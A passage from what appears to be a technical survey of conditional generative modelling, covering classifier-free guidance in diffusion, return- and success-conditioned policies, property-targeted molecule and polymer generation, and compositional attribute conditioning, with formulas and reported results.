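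Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that when guided DDPM's steps are infinitely small, each one combines a deterministic denoising step towards p(x|a) with a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards more probable samples. The random walk's target is a tilted distribution with strength 2γ − 1. At γ = 3, the strength is 5, and the target has a variance of 0.33 in this example. The sampler takes only one Langevin step at each noise level and ends with a variance of 0.39.

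### Towards the far edge of a class

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, study classes that do not overlap. Each sample's class is then certain, so tilting has no effect, as with the photos that show the hair. They prove that guidance still moves samples towards the part of the requested class furthest from the other class. If the classes occupy two separate intervals, nearly all samples end up close to the far edge when γ is large. An attribute classifier cannot detect this, because samples at the edge belong to the class as surely as any others.

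The effect comes from the noisy stages of sampling, when the sample could still belong to either class and guidance pushes it strongly away from the wrong one. By the time the class is clear, guidance has already moved the sample far out in that direction.

Chidambaram and colleagues also analyse the overlapping classes N(−1,1) and N(1,1) from the earlier sections. When γ is large enough, nearly all guided samples for the second class, whose mean is 1, lie above √(γ − 1). Even at a moderate strength of γ = 3, a numerical calculation with perfect predictions and a deterministic sampler gives a median of about 2.0, compared with about 1.4 for the tilted distribution.

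### An exact solution for two peaks

In these examples each condition has only one kind of sample. A real prompt usually covers several, such as a dog facing left and a dog facing right. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for such a case. In its simplest version, p(x|a) is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, N(−3,1) and N(3,1), and the unconditional model is N(0,1).

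The derivation has three steps:

1. N(0,1) stays the same when a suitable amount of standard normal noise replaces part of the data, so the unconditional model does not move the samples at all. Guidance then simply multiplies the conditional model's movement by γ.
2. The multiplied movement is exactly right for a different unguided model, whose peaks have their centres at −3γ and 3γ and have variance γ. With γ = 3, the centres are at −9 and 9 and the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73.
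3. That other model would need starting noise with variance γ, but the real sampler starts with variance 1. Small starting values are therefore too common, and so are the samples that develop from them. A density multiplier, W(x), accounts for the difference.

For γ = 3 the multiplier is

W(x) = √3 · exp(−[Φ⁻¹(F(x))]²)

where F(x) is the share of the two wide peaks that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point of a standard normal distribution. Around the right-hand peak it has these values:

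| Position | x | F(x) | W(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation inside | 7.27 | 0.579 | 1.66 |
| Centre | 9 | 0.750 | 1.10 |
| One standard deviation outside | 10.73 | 0.921 | 0.24 |

The multiplier lowers the density on the outer side of each peak and raises it on the inner side, so the highest points are at about −8.25 and 8.25 instead of −9 and 9. About two thirds of the samples in the right-hand peak lie between 6.7 and 9.4, compared with between 2 and 4 in p(x|a), so the guided samples are almost entirely outside the range of the data. Guidance keeps both peaks but moves them roughly three times as far from the average.

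The tilting formula, applied to the same two densities, produces peaks at −9 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 1, narrower than the guided peaks. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, however, guidance made the samples less varied than tilting would, so which of the two removes more variety depends on the distributions.

Pfrommer and colleagues find the same two effects in many dimensions. Guidance magnifies the features that set each group of samples apart, and it concentrates the samples around the image that the sampler would produce if the starting noise were zero.

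They also prove that the multiplier falls off no faster than a normal curve with variance γ/(γ − 1), measured in units of the spread within one group. This variance is always more than 1, so the multiplier cannot concentrate everything at one point, however large γ is. But the guarantee is weak for groups that are far away. At γ = 3, it allows the multiplier to fall to e⁻¹², or about six millionths of its maximum, at a distance of six standard deviations.

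The exact results depend on strong assumptions:

- The unconditional model is a single normal distribution.
- All the groups within a condition have the same shape and spread as the unconditional model.
- Every group's centre is equally far from the unconditional mean, in units of that spread.
- The network's predictions are perfect and the sampler is deterministic.

Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that the shared spread is unrealistic, since images in general vary more than images for one prompt. They chose a simple unconditional distribution because real networks produce much poorer images without a condition than with one. The formula therefore describes guidance with a crude unconditional model, while the earlier proofs assume a perfect one.

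### Tests on real image models

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer text-to-image model FLUX.2 Klein and two models they trained on ImageNet. For the main measurements, they generated 10,000 images for each condition and guidance strength, using the same starting noise each time. They grouped the images by similarity and followed each group as γ rose to 12. The groups moved away from the unconditional average, as predicted, and showed no net movement in random directions. Their distributions also became lopsided in the way the multiplier predicts.

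Another experiment with FLUX.2 Klein tested which images would become dominant under guidance. The researchers tried 54 prompts that left a simple choice open, such as the direction an animal faces or the colour of a flower, and kept the 29 for which both options were reasonably common without guidance. A vision-language model labelled 512 images per prompt at each guidance strength. To predict which option would dominate, the researchers generated images from starting noise with its coarse structure removed. They did not set the noise to exactly zero because that often gave badly distorted pictures.

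For prompts with a nearly even split at γ = 1, the predicted option became more common as γ rose, but the other did not disappear. The main results show only the five prompts with the largest increases, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its usual size. They show that guidance can change the proportions of a feature the prompt does not mention. For example, a user who raises γ to get a better flower may also get flowers in fewer colours.

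### Attributes that nobody asked to change

A related problem arises when a user wants to change only one of several attributes in the condition. An image editor may describe a photo as "man, young, not smiling" and regenerate it as "man, young, smiling". Guidance multiplies the effect of the whole description, so the man may come out more masculine and younger-looking as well as smiling. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. Unlike leakage that a model learns from correlations, it can happen even if the attributes are unrelated in the data.

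They demonstrated it on 64-by-64-pixel celebrity photos with three attributes: smiling, sex and age. As γ rose, the requested change became clearer, but attributes that should have stayed the same also changed more. In one example, asking for a smile made the person look older and added glasses. In mammograms, a stronger request to change breast density also produced more of the circular skin markers that appear in some scans.

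Their remedy, factored guidance, gives each group of attributes its own strength:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + Σₘ γₘ · [ε(xₜ, aₘ) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

Here aₘ is the condition with every attribute outside group m blanked out. For editing, one group contains the attributes to change and any others affected by the change, and the other group contains the rest. The user can then set a high γ for the first group and a low one for the second. This requires no new training if the network represents each attribute separately, but each step needs one prediction per group plus the unconditional prediction.

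Xia and colleagues scored the results by the change in AUC relative to γ = 1, where AUC measures how well a classifier separates images with and without an attribute. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised the AUC by 10.7 points for attributes that should have stayed the same. Factored guidance raised it by only 0.6 points for those attributes and still raised it by 7.6 for sex. With celebrity photos, factored guidance also made an edit easier to reverse, which suggests that it preserved more of the original person.

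The method assumes that the attribute groups are independent given the noisy image. Xia and colleagues chose attributes they could treat as independent, which makes amplification easy to identify but leaves out the harder cases. They advise keeping closely related attributes in the same group, where they share one guidance strength. The network receives partly blanked conditions only during sampling, because training blanks either the whole condition or none of it. They saw no artefacts from this mismatch, but expect it could matter with many groups or strong guidance. The method does not apply directly to free-text prompts, which have no ready-made list of attributes to separate.

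### Samplers that correct for guidance

Factored guidance decides which attributes to strengthen, but it leaves the mismatch with the tilted distribution in place. Moufad and colleagues try to correct that mismatch with a procedure that resembles Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that repeatedly redraws part of a sample:

1. Generate an image with little or no guidance, which preserves variety.
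2. Add a moderate amount of noise to it.
3. Remove that noise with stronger guidance, then repeat from step 2.

The procedure works because the missing term is small at low noise levels. The overall composition comes from the unguided image, and guidance affects only what the added noise has hidden. Adding less noise reduces the error, but each round then changes the image less, so more rounds are needed.

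Moufad and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 50,000 images per run and gave every method 32 sampling steps in total. The table shows the results for the larger of two models, averaged over three runs.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Precision (realism) | Recall (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guidance | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Guidance only at middle noise levels | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
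| Gibbs-like guidance | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Gibbs-like guidance improved both realism and variety without extra steps, but so did simply switching guidance off at very high and very low noise levels. On the smaller model, the simpler method had better FID (1.71, compared with 1.78) and recall, while Gibbs-like guidance had better precision. Gibbs-like guidance worked best with two rounds of adding and removing noise. Using more rounds with the same total number of steps left too few steps for each round and made the images worse.

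These scores compare the output with real images, so they do not measure whether the output follows the tilted distribution. The best settings used substantial noise and only two rounds, far from the conditions under which the theory guarantees that it does. This hardly matters to most users, who want good, varied pictures rather than samples from a particular distribution.

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, take an approach like the sequential Monte Carlo methods for text. Their program denoises a group of K images with ordinary guidance and gives each one a weight. During each short stretch of denoising, the logarithm of the weight grows in proportion to

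γ(γ − 1) · ‖∇ log p(xₜ|a) − ∇ log p(xₜ)‖²

The program then draws images from the group in proportion to their weights. An image gains weight when the condition makes a large difference for it, which compensates for what guidance leaves out. At γ = 1, the expression is zero, so all images count equally.

Computing the weights takes almost no extra computation, because guidance has already computed both gradients. But as with text, the method is exact only in the limit of a very large group, and a user who wants one image has to generate K of them. The gradients also have to be accurate. Skreta and colleagues report an improvement over ordinary guidance for text-to-image generation. Moufad and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two gives better images for the same computation.

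Another option is to keep ordinary guidance and choose a different γ for each noise level. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) learn these values by making the actual output as close as possible to a chosen tilted distribution. Their objective rewards samples that fit the condition and penalises departures from the original data. On ImageNet and a set of captioned photos, the learned schedules matched or improved on constant guidance. Sampling takes no extra steps, but learning the schedule first requires repeatedly generating images.

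A weakness of the learned schedules is that their training objective only lightly penalises omitting rare groups. The objective uses the divergence KL(output ‖ target), which averages over the images that the sampler produces. If the target contains 10% men and the sampler produces none, the penalty for getting the proportion wrong is only log(1/0.9), about 0.11. Under maximum-likelihood training, the penalty would grow without limit as the sampler's proportion of men approached zero.

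### Why users prefer guided samples

With a perfect network, γ = 1 would produce exactly p(x|a), and there would be little reason to accept these distortions. Real networks are imperfect, and their samples at γ = 1 often look poor. Bradley and Nakkiran note that these images tend to be incoherent and to ignore parts of the prompt, even with large models, and that the reasons are unclear. Moufad and colleagues found that text-to-image and text-to-audio models needed some guidance even for the first draft in their method.

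One explanation is that guidance cancels some of the network's errors. An imperfect model tends to spread its samples too widely, including over images unlike any in the data. The unconditional model does this even more, so moving away from its prediction also moves away from bad images. Autoguidance replaces the unconditional model with a smaller or less trained version of the conditional one, and this also improves the images. Since both models then receive the same condition, the gain can't come only from giving the condition more weight. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that better unconditional models could make guidance less useful.

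The same errors limit how far users can raise γ. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that strong enough guidance can produce samples entirely outside the data, even if the network's average error is tiny. In their analysis, strong guidance first carries a sample beyond the edge of the data and then brings it back. Few training examples lie beyond that edge, so the network's predictions there can be badly wrong and the sample may never return. They therefore recommend the highest γ at which samples do not go past the edge and come back.

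The best guidance strength γ also depends on the measure. FID is best at fairly low γ, while the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently, keeps rising with γ. Someone who picks one good picture from a batch will therefore tend to choose a higher γ than someone who needs the whole batch to be representative.

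## Conditioning on a number: returns, measured properties and intensity

Attributes such as "blond" or "favourable" have only a few possible values, and the training data can hold thousands of examples of each. A user may instead request a number, such as the temperature at which a plastic should soften or the score a game-playing program should reach. Few training examples share exactly the same value, so the model has to learn how samples change as the number changes. Adherence is also a matter of degree, so researchers usually report the average gap between the requested and achieved values.

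A generative model can fail to produce a requested number for two reasons. The number may lie outside the range of the training data, where the model has no examples. Or it may depend partly on something the model does not control, such as the roll of a die, in which case more examples do not help.

### Turning a number into an input

A one-hot vector has one entry per category, so it can't represent an arbitrary number such as 6.3. The simplest alternative is to multiply the number by a list of learned weights, which turns it into a vector. In *PolymerGPT*, Pyle, Gadari and colleagues (2026) do this in a model that writes the chemical structures of polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, as text. They put the vector in front of the text, where it works like a control tag.

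In *PropMolFlow*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) also tested an encoding called Gaussian expansion. It spaces several bell-shaped curves evenly between the lowest and highest training values and records each curve's height at the requested value. The table shows these heights for an invented property that ranges from 0 to 10, using five curves with a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Requested value | Curve at 0 | Curve at 2.5 | Curve at 5 | Curve at 7.5 | Curve at 10 |
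|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Similar requested values get similar codes, so the network can apply what it learned from molecules with a value of 6 to a request for 7. A request for 20 gets a code of almost all zeros, which did not occur in training. Using the raw number would instead give the network an unusually large input. Neither encoding contains information about what a molecule with a value of 20 looks like.

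### When luck produces the requested outcome

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as moves in a game. Reinforcement learning usually finds a good policy by estimating how much reward each action leads to. Return-conditioned policies, such as Decision Transformer (2021), skip that estimate and learn from recorded games, each labelled with its return, or total reward. The network learns to predict the player's next action from the current state of the game and the reward still to come. To play well, the user requests a high return and carries out the actions the network predicts.

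Suppose a player has two actions. The safe one always returns 5. The gamble returns 10 one time in five and otherwise 0, so it returns 2 on average. In the recorded games, players chose each action half the time. Only the gamble can return 10, so a perfectly trained policy conditioned on a return of 10 always chooses it. That policy averages 2, while choosing at random would average 3.5.

The policy has learned the correct conditional probability, because only the gamble can lead to a return of 10. But the gamble won in every recorded game with that return, and it still wins only one time in five when the policy chooses it. Choosing the gamble is an intervention on the action, and it cannot reproduce the good luck that partly explains a recorded return of 10.

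*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can happen even when a safe action would meet the request. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third action also loses on average. If the recorded players chose all three equally often, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much training data it has.

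They also prove when return conditioning works. Suppose the policy has learned the recorded action probabilities perfectly and the requested outcome sometimes occurs in the data. The policy then achieves that outcome every time if and only if knowing that a game ended that way does not help predict the next state from the states and actions so far. The gamble fails this test because knowing that the game paid 10 raises the probability of a win from 20% to 100%.

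### Conditioning on an average return

The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, replaces each game's return with the average return of similar play. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded games into groups. Training rewards it when the group helps to predict the player's actions and penalises it when the group helps a second network to predict the environment's response.
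2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

The penalty in the first stage keeps lucky and unlucky games together. Without the reward for predicting actions, the network could avoid the penalty by putting every game into one group. In the example with payments of 5 and 10, the ideal groups are the safe games, which average 5, and the gambles, which average 2. A user who requests 5 gets the safe action, and no game is labelled 10 any more.

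Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. They used three games that involve chance: their gambling example, Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes fails to use the rightmost column, and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum.

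| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

It is unclear how much ESPER improves on Decision Transformer in Connect Four, because Paster and colleagues give conflicting figures for Decision Transformer. Their results list a return of 0.80, but they write elsewhere that it could not exceed 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER's return is higher than both. In 2048, users could set ESPER's win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80% by changing the requested return. Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000, as the theory predicts.

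Earlier tests mostly didn't reveal the problem because they used Atari games and simulated robots, where the same actions nearly always have the same result. ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and the competition between its two networks can make training unstable. Conservative Q-learning also solved the gambling game, so users who only want the highest average return could use it instead.

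### What imitating success optimises

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in 2022 that return conditioning recovers the best policy only under strong assumptions. In the two-action example, returns of 5 and 10 both occur in the data, but requesting 5 works perfectly and requesting 10 fails. The assumptions need to be strong because the user has to know in advance which return a player can reliably achieve.

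Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends a simpler version of the method. Success conditioning labels each attempt a success or a failure and imitates only the successes. Developers often train language models this way, by fine-tuning them on their own correct answers. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that the original policy takes action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

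π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the probability of eventual success after action a, and V(s) is the average of Q over the original policy's actions. An action that succeeds more often than average becomes more likely in proportion to its success rate. For example, if the average is 50%, an action that always succeeds becomes twice as likely. If the original policy chose that action once in a thousand times, the conditioned policy chooses it only twice.

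Russo proves that this policy solves an optimisation problem exactly. Among all policies within a certain distance of the original, it has the largest estimated improvement, where the estimate assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The distance is the χ² divergence, Σ π₀ · (π/π₀ − 1)², averaged over the states that occur in successful attempts. It heavily penalises making rare actions common. The limit on the distance comes from the data and is the average of a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

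I(s) = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²

The standard deviation and mean are over the original policy's actions. In every state, action-influence equals both the χ² change in the policy and the relative gain in success from using the new policy for one step. The gain from using it at every step is at least as large, so perfect success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

Success conditioning may barely raise the success rate. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the original policy chooses each half the time. Action-influence is then 0.0001, and success conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, whereas always choosing the better action would give 50.5%. This small change is easy to detect, because a developer can calculate it by comparing the two policies on the successful attempts already collected, without running new ones.

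### Choosing what counts as success

The guarantee covers the success rate, so it helps with average reward only if "success" reflects average reward. Russo describes a label that does. If returns run from 0 to 10, the program marks each game as a success with a probability of one tenth of its return. Applied to the two-action example, this and the other possible conditions give these results:

| Condition | Safe action chosen | Average payment |
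|---|---|---|
| None (the recorded play) | 50% | 3.50 |
| Success drawn with probability return/10 | 71% | 4.14 |
| Return of at least 5 | 83% | 4.50 |
| Return of exactly 5 | 100% | 5.00 |
| Return of exactly 10 | 0% | 2.00 |

The random label gives a reliable but modest gain of 18%, equal to the action-influence. A threshold of 5 does better because it separates the actions more sharply. The safe action always passes it, while the gamble passes a fifth of the time. Only the gamble ever passes a threshold of 10.

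Russo's general formula gives the gain in expected reward at a given state, divided by the gain from the random label. This ratio is the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences, multiplied by the correlation between an action's chance of meeting the chosen condition and its average reward. For the threshold of 5, it is 1.56 × 1, which matches the table, where the gains are 1.00 and 0.64. For a return of 10, it is 2.33 × (−1). The correlation is negative because the action more likely to reach 10 has the lower average reward.

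This agrees with the findings of Paster and colleagues, who conditioned on a particular return but judged the policy by its average return. The defence is limited because its proofs assume perfect conditioning, and a network trained on limited data can still make the policy worse. The proofs also guarantee only an improvement on the recorded behaviour, which is a much weaker result than achieving the requested return.

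Luck matters much less for a text generator, because the model generates every token. If success depends only on the finished text, a perfectly conditioned model succeeds every time. Similarly, a molecule generator specifies all the atoms and bonds, which largely determine the molecule's properties. The main difficulty with molecules is achieving requested property values that are rare or absent in the training data.

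### Molecules with rare properties

Zeng and colleagues trained their molecule generator on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules with calculated properties. The generator uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move random noise towards the data. One property in QM9 is the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied electron level and its lowest empty one. When the requested gaps followed their distribution in the data, the average error in the gap was 0.39 electronvolts (eV). The error was 0.87 eV for a baseline given only the number of atoms and 1.47 eV for random molecules from the data.

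To test rare values, they requested the 99th percentile of each property and generated 1,000 molecules for each. One training molecule in a hundred has a higher value, so these targets are within the training range, although the paper calls this an out-of-distribution test. They discarded chemically impossible molecules and checked the rest with density functional theory, the kind of quantum-chemical calculation that had produced the training values.

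For polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons, the results centred almost exactly on the target. For the HOMO-LUMO gap, the target was 9.36 eV and the results centred on about 8.95 eV. Zeng and colleagues attribute this 0.41 eV shortfall to the lack of training examples near the target. The shortfall is about as large as the average error for ordinary requests, but here most of the molecules fall below the target.

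### Targets near and beyond the edge of the data

Pyle and colleagues requested polymers at six target values of the glass-transition temperature, at which a polymer changes from hard and glassy to soft. They say these targets cover the training range and extend beyond it. The training data consists of hypothetical polymers whose glass-transition temperatures average about 499 kelvin (K), with a standard deviation of 62 K. For each target, they generated about 50,000 polymers and estimated their glass-transition temperatures with a separate neural network. The table compares a medium-sized model trained on 1 million polymers with a larger one trained on 100 million.

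| Requested (K) | Medium model, 1 million polymers | Large model, 100 million polymers |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 277.5 | 264.0 |
| 350 | 355.9 | 346.8 |
| 400 | 401.9 | 397.6 |
| 450 | 445.1 | 443.7 |
| 500 | 486.6 | 484.2 |
| 600 | 553.0 | 556.5 |

The samples' averages are close to the targets in the middle of the range but move towards the training average at both ends. More data and a larger model halved the error at 250 K but barely changed it at 600 K, even though 250 K is four standard deviations from the training average and 600 K is only 1.6.

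A chemist who wants one polymer at 600 K could still screen the output. The medium model's estimates have a standard deviation of 36 K at that target, so about a tenth would reach 600 K if they are normally distributed. Screening only works if the estimates are reliable at such temperatures.

Extreme requests can also produce more broken molecules. *Latent Flow Matching for Molecular Graph Generation* (Goupillon, Bresson and colleagues, 2026) controls molecular weight and logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. Its model generates a compressed code and decodes it into a molecule. The model receives the target as an input, and a property predictor also steers the later steps towards it. On molecules with up to 16 heavy atoms, this steering reduced the average error in logP from 0.282 to 0.154 and in weight from 3.04 to 2.58.

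The average weight and logP of the valid molecules stayed close to the target over a wide range. When the requests followed the distribution of the training data, about 93% of the molecules were chemically valid, but that average mostly reflects requests for common values. When Goupillon and colleagues measured validity separately for each target, it fell mainly at rare values and beyond the training range. The share of invalid molecules should therefore be reported next to the achieved value, which is calculated only from valid ones.

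### Larger and smaller particles

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can You Grow?*, tested models at radii of 6, 7, 29 and 30 ångströms (Å), outside the training range of 8 to 28 Å. The models received a crystal's repeating unit, a radius and a list of atoms, and had to arrange the atoms into a spherical particle. Because the list fixed the number of atoms, the test measures the quality of the structure, not whether its size matches the request.

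Three of the five models had position errors about 13% larger outside the training range than inside it, and the other two failed at every size. The difference in particle size alone would produce almost exactly this increase. The three models' errors grew in proportion to the radius, and the test radii average 18 Å outside the range and 16 Å inside it, a ratio of 1.125. The increase is therefore not evidence of a sudden failure at the edge of the training data.

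The structures were also poor inside the range. Two of the three better models, ADiT and FlowMM, had average errors of 7.15 and 11.55 Å, compared with about 12.4 Å for placing every atom at the centre of the particle. Polat and colleagues had shrunk all the models to about 500,000 parameters to compare them fairly, but a 47-million-parameter version of one of the failed models still had an error of 17.63 Å.

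The errors in bond length are more informative, because bonds do not get longer as a particle grows. Outside the training range, these errors rose by a third for FlowMM and hardly changed for the other two of the better models. How much extrapolation increases the error therefore depends on the model and on which part of the structure the test measures.

### When the property predictor fails too

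Most of these experiments need a way to estimate the properties of new molecules. Laboratory measurements are slow and quantum-chemical calculations take a lot of computation, so researchers often use a neural network as a predictor. Like the generator, the predictor is less reliable for extreme values if its training data contains few of them, and it tends to give estimates closer to the average. A generator that reaches the target may then appear to miss it. The opposite can also happen when the two networks learn the same wrong pattern from the same data, because the predictor then wrongly estimates that the generator's molecules reach the target.

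Zeng and colleagues measured this effect on about 900 generated molecules per property by comparing density functional theory with a predictor that had the same architecture as the generator. For the HOMO-LUMO gap, the two estimates differed by 0.204 eV on average, while the predictor's normal error was 0.043 eV. For polarisability, the difference was about nine times the normal error. The predictor also made the generator look slightly more accurate than it was. In the test at the 99th percentile, however, the predictor and the calculations gave almost the same distribution of gaps, so a predictor does not always fail at rare values.

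The polymer results are harder to interpret because all the achieved temperatures in the table are predictions. The predictor's typical error on held-out polymers is 35 K, about as large as the generator's apparent error at most targets. Its training data came from a different population, and Pyle and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable outside that data. Such unreliability could explain why a better generator made so little difference at 600 K. They also found two known polymers among those generated for 250 K, with measured values of 253 and 257 K. These results are encouraging, but two polymers are far too few to validate the predictor.

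Their results for crystallinity, the share of a polymer with an ordered structure, are hard to interpret because the predictor was weak. Even when they requested the training average for every property, including a crystallinity of 41.4%, the predicted crystallinity averaged only 24.7%. The predictor explained less than half of the variation in its own test data, and most of its training examples had low crystallinity. The generator may have missed the target, or the predictor may have underestimated the result, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

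### From slightly to very playful

Writers often want to set the strength of an attribute, for example by asking for text that is slightly, fairly or very playful. These words have an order but no agreed distances between them. Some programs instead specify playfulness on a scale from 0 to 10, but the meaning of a 7 still depends on how the model interprets it.

Guidance strength, γ, offers a numerical setting with some theory behind it. If the output follows the tilted distribution, p(x) · p(a|x)^γ, then

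d/dγ E[log p(a|x)] = Var[log p(a|x)]

where E and Var are the average and variance over the output at that γ. A variance cannot be negative, so the average log-score of the attribute never falls as γ rises.

The increase is uneven, though. Suppose a third of all texts have a 20% probability of counting as playful, a third have 50% and a third have 90%. The output's average is then 0.53 at γ = 0, 0.69 at γ = 1, 0.78 at γ = 2, 0.86 at γ = 4 and 0.90 at γ = 8. Most of the increase here comes at low γ, and no setting can raise the average above 0.90. The scores measure a classifier's confidence that a text is playful, so a reader may not find a text rated 0.9 much more playful than one rated 0.7. Practical methods that adjust one token at a time only approximate this distribution, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

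In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns words in a prompt into controls. In "write a funny blog post", for example, the word "funny" becomes a slider. Moving it changes next-token probabilities during generation, without further training. The program also highlights the parts of the text that each control affected.

Zhang and colleagues report that this gives stronger and better-calibrated control than writing the intensity into the prompt. In their study, 12 participants also came closer to their intended style with the sliders than with prompts alone. That result supports the sliders as a writing tool, but it is weak evidence that the output's intensity rises steadily with the setting, because someone who can see the text and readjust the slider can reach the right style even if the scale is uneven. A direct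 test would generate many texts at each setting, have readers rate them without knowing the setting, and check whether the average rating always rises with the setting and whether equal steps produce similar changes.

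## Requesting several attributes at once

Users often want a combination of attributes, such as a blond man with glasses or an email that is both polite and persuasive. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than any dataset. Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and the 40 labels in CelebA have about 1.1 trillion. CelebA has about 200,000 photos, so it can cover at most about one combination in five million.

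Rare attributes make the shortage worse. If each of ten independent attributes occurs in 20% of samples, only about one sample in ten million has all ten. For many requests, a model therefore has to combine attributes that never all occur together in its training samples.

### Adding the scores of single attributes

A diffusion sampler follows the gradient ∇ log p(x|a), which researchers call the score. One way to request two attributes, a and b, is to add their scores. Bayes' rule gives

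p(x|a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a, b|x)

If p(a, b|x) equals p(a|x) · p(b|x), the right-hand side is proportional to p(x|a) · p(x|b) / p(x), and taking gradients of the logarithm gives

∇ log p(x|a, b) = ∇ log p(x|a) + ∇ log p(x|b) − ∇ log p(x)

None of the three terms requires a training example with both attributes. A developer can train a separate model for each attribute, or one model in which any attribute can be left blank.

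The step from p(a, b|x) to the product assumes conditional independence, which means that once x is known, learning that it has attribute a doesn't change the probability of b. A clear photo meets this condition even if hair colour and sex are correlated in the population, because it shows both, but a noisy image may not. Suppose that, in the collection of 1,000 photos, a noisy image gives some evidence about the person's sex but no direct evidence about their hair. If the probability of a man is q, the probability of a blond man is 0.04q, which is highest when the image is clearly of a man. The product of the separate probabilities is q · (0.36 − 0.32q), which is highest at q ≈ 0.56. Adding the scores therefore favours images of people whose sex is ambiguous. If a fifth of men and a fifth of women were blond, the two formulas would agree, both giving 0.2q.

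### Coloured digits with missing combinations

In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested how much this assumption matters. They coloured handwritten digits in ten colours, giving 100 combinations, and trained diffusion models on three versions of the data. The first had full support, meaning that every combination occurred, and all were equally common. In the second, non-uniform version, every combination still occurred, but two assigned colours made up about half of each digit's images. The third had partial support, with only 19 of the 100 combinations. Each digit appeared in two colours, except for 9, which had one.

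Gaudi and colleagues measured dependence between the attributes by using the diffusion model as a classifier. They added noise to an image, had the model predict the noise under each possible digit and colour, and treated the conditions with the smallest errors as the most probable. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities of digit-colour pairs with the product of the separate probabilities for digit and colour. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. Some of the reported values exceed 1, the usual maximum when the divergence is measured in bits, so the values are useful only for comparing models.

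The table shows adherence, the percentage of images in which both the digit and the colour are right. The partial-support tests used combinations that were missing from training.

| Training data | Pair requested directly | Scores added | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 99.98 | 98.15 | 0.16 |
| Non-uniform | 99.98 | 86.10 | 0.30 |
| Partial support | 33.14 | 7.40 | 2.75 |

Unequal frequencies made adding scores less reliable, because the score for "4" was learned mainly from 4s in their two assigned colours. They did not harm direct requests, because the model had examples of every pair. When combinations were missing, both methods failed most of the time. Training a separate model for each attribute hardly helped, with adherence of 82.61% under unequal frequencies and 10.85% with missing combinations.

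### Where the added scores point

Gaudi and colleagues also give an example that can be solved exactly. Two attributes each take the value −1 or +1, and each combination produces a cloud of points centred on those coordinates. The training data includes the clouds at (−1, −1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and the user requests the missing one at (+1, +1).

In this data, every point whose first attribute is +1 belongs to the cloud at (+1, −1), so the score for that attribute points there. Similarly, the score for the second attribute points to (−1, +1). Adding the two scores and subtracting the unconditional score produces a cluster of samples between those two clouds, far from (+1, +1).

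CoInD corrects this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

λ · ‖ε(xₜ, a, b) − ε(xₜ, a) − ε(xₜ, b) + ε(xₜ, ∅)‖²

Here ε is the network's noise prediction and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the prediction for a pair of attributes equals the combination of their separate predictions. With more than two attributes, each training step uses a random pair, which limits the extra computation.

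If the penalty is zero for all four combinations in the example, the missing score must equal the sum of the scores at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), minus the score at (−1, −1). The same arithmetic on the centres gives (1 − 1 + 1, −1 + 1 + 1) = (1, 1), which is the correct centre. This works because the example satisfies the method's assumption that the effect of one attribute doesn't depend on the value of the other.

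### What the penalty gained

The penalty raised adherence for added scores from 86.10% to 99.95% on the non-uniform data and from 7.40% to 52.38% with partial support. It also raised adherence for direct requests for missing combinations from 33.14% to 68.82%. With partial support, the penalty reduced measured dependence from 2.75 to 1.17 but did not eliminate it.

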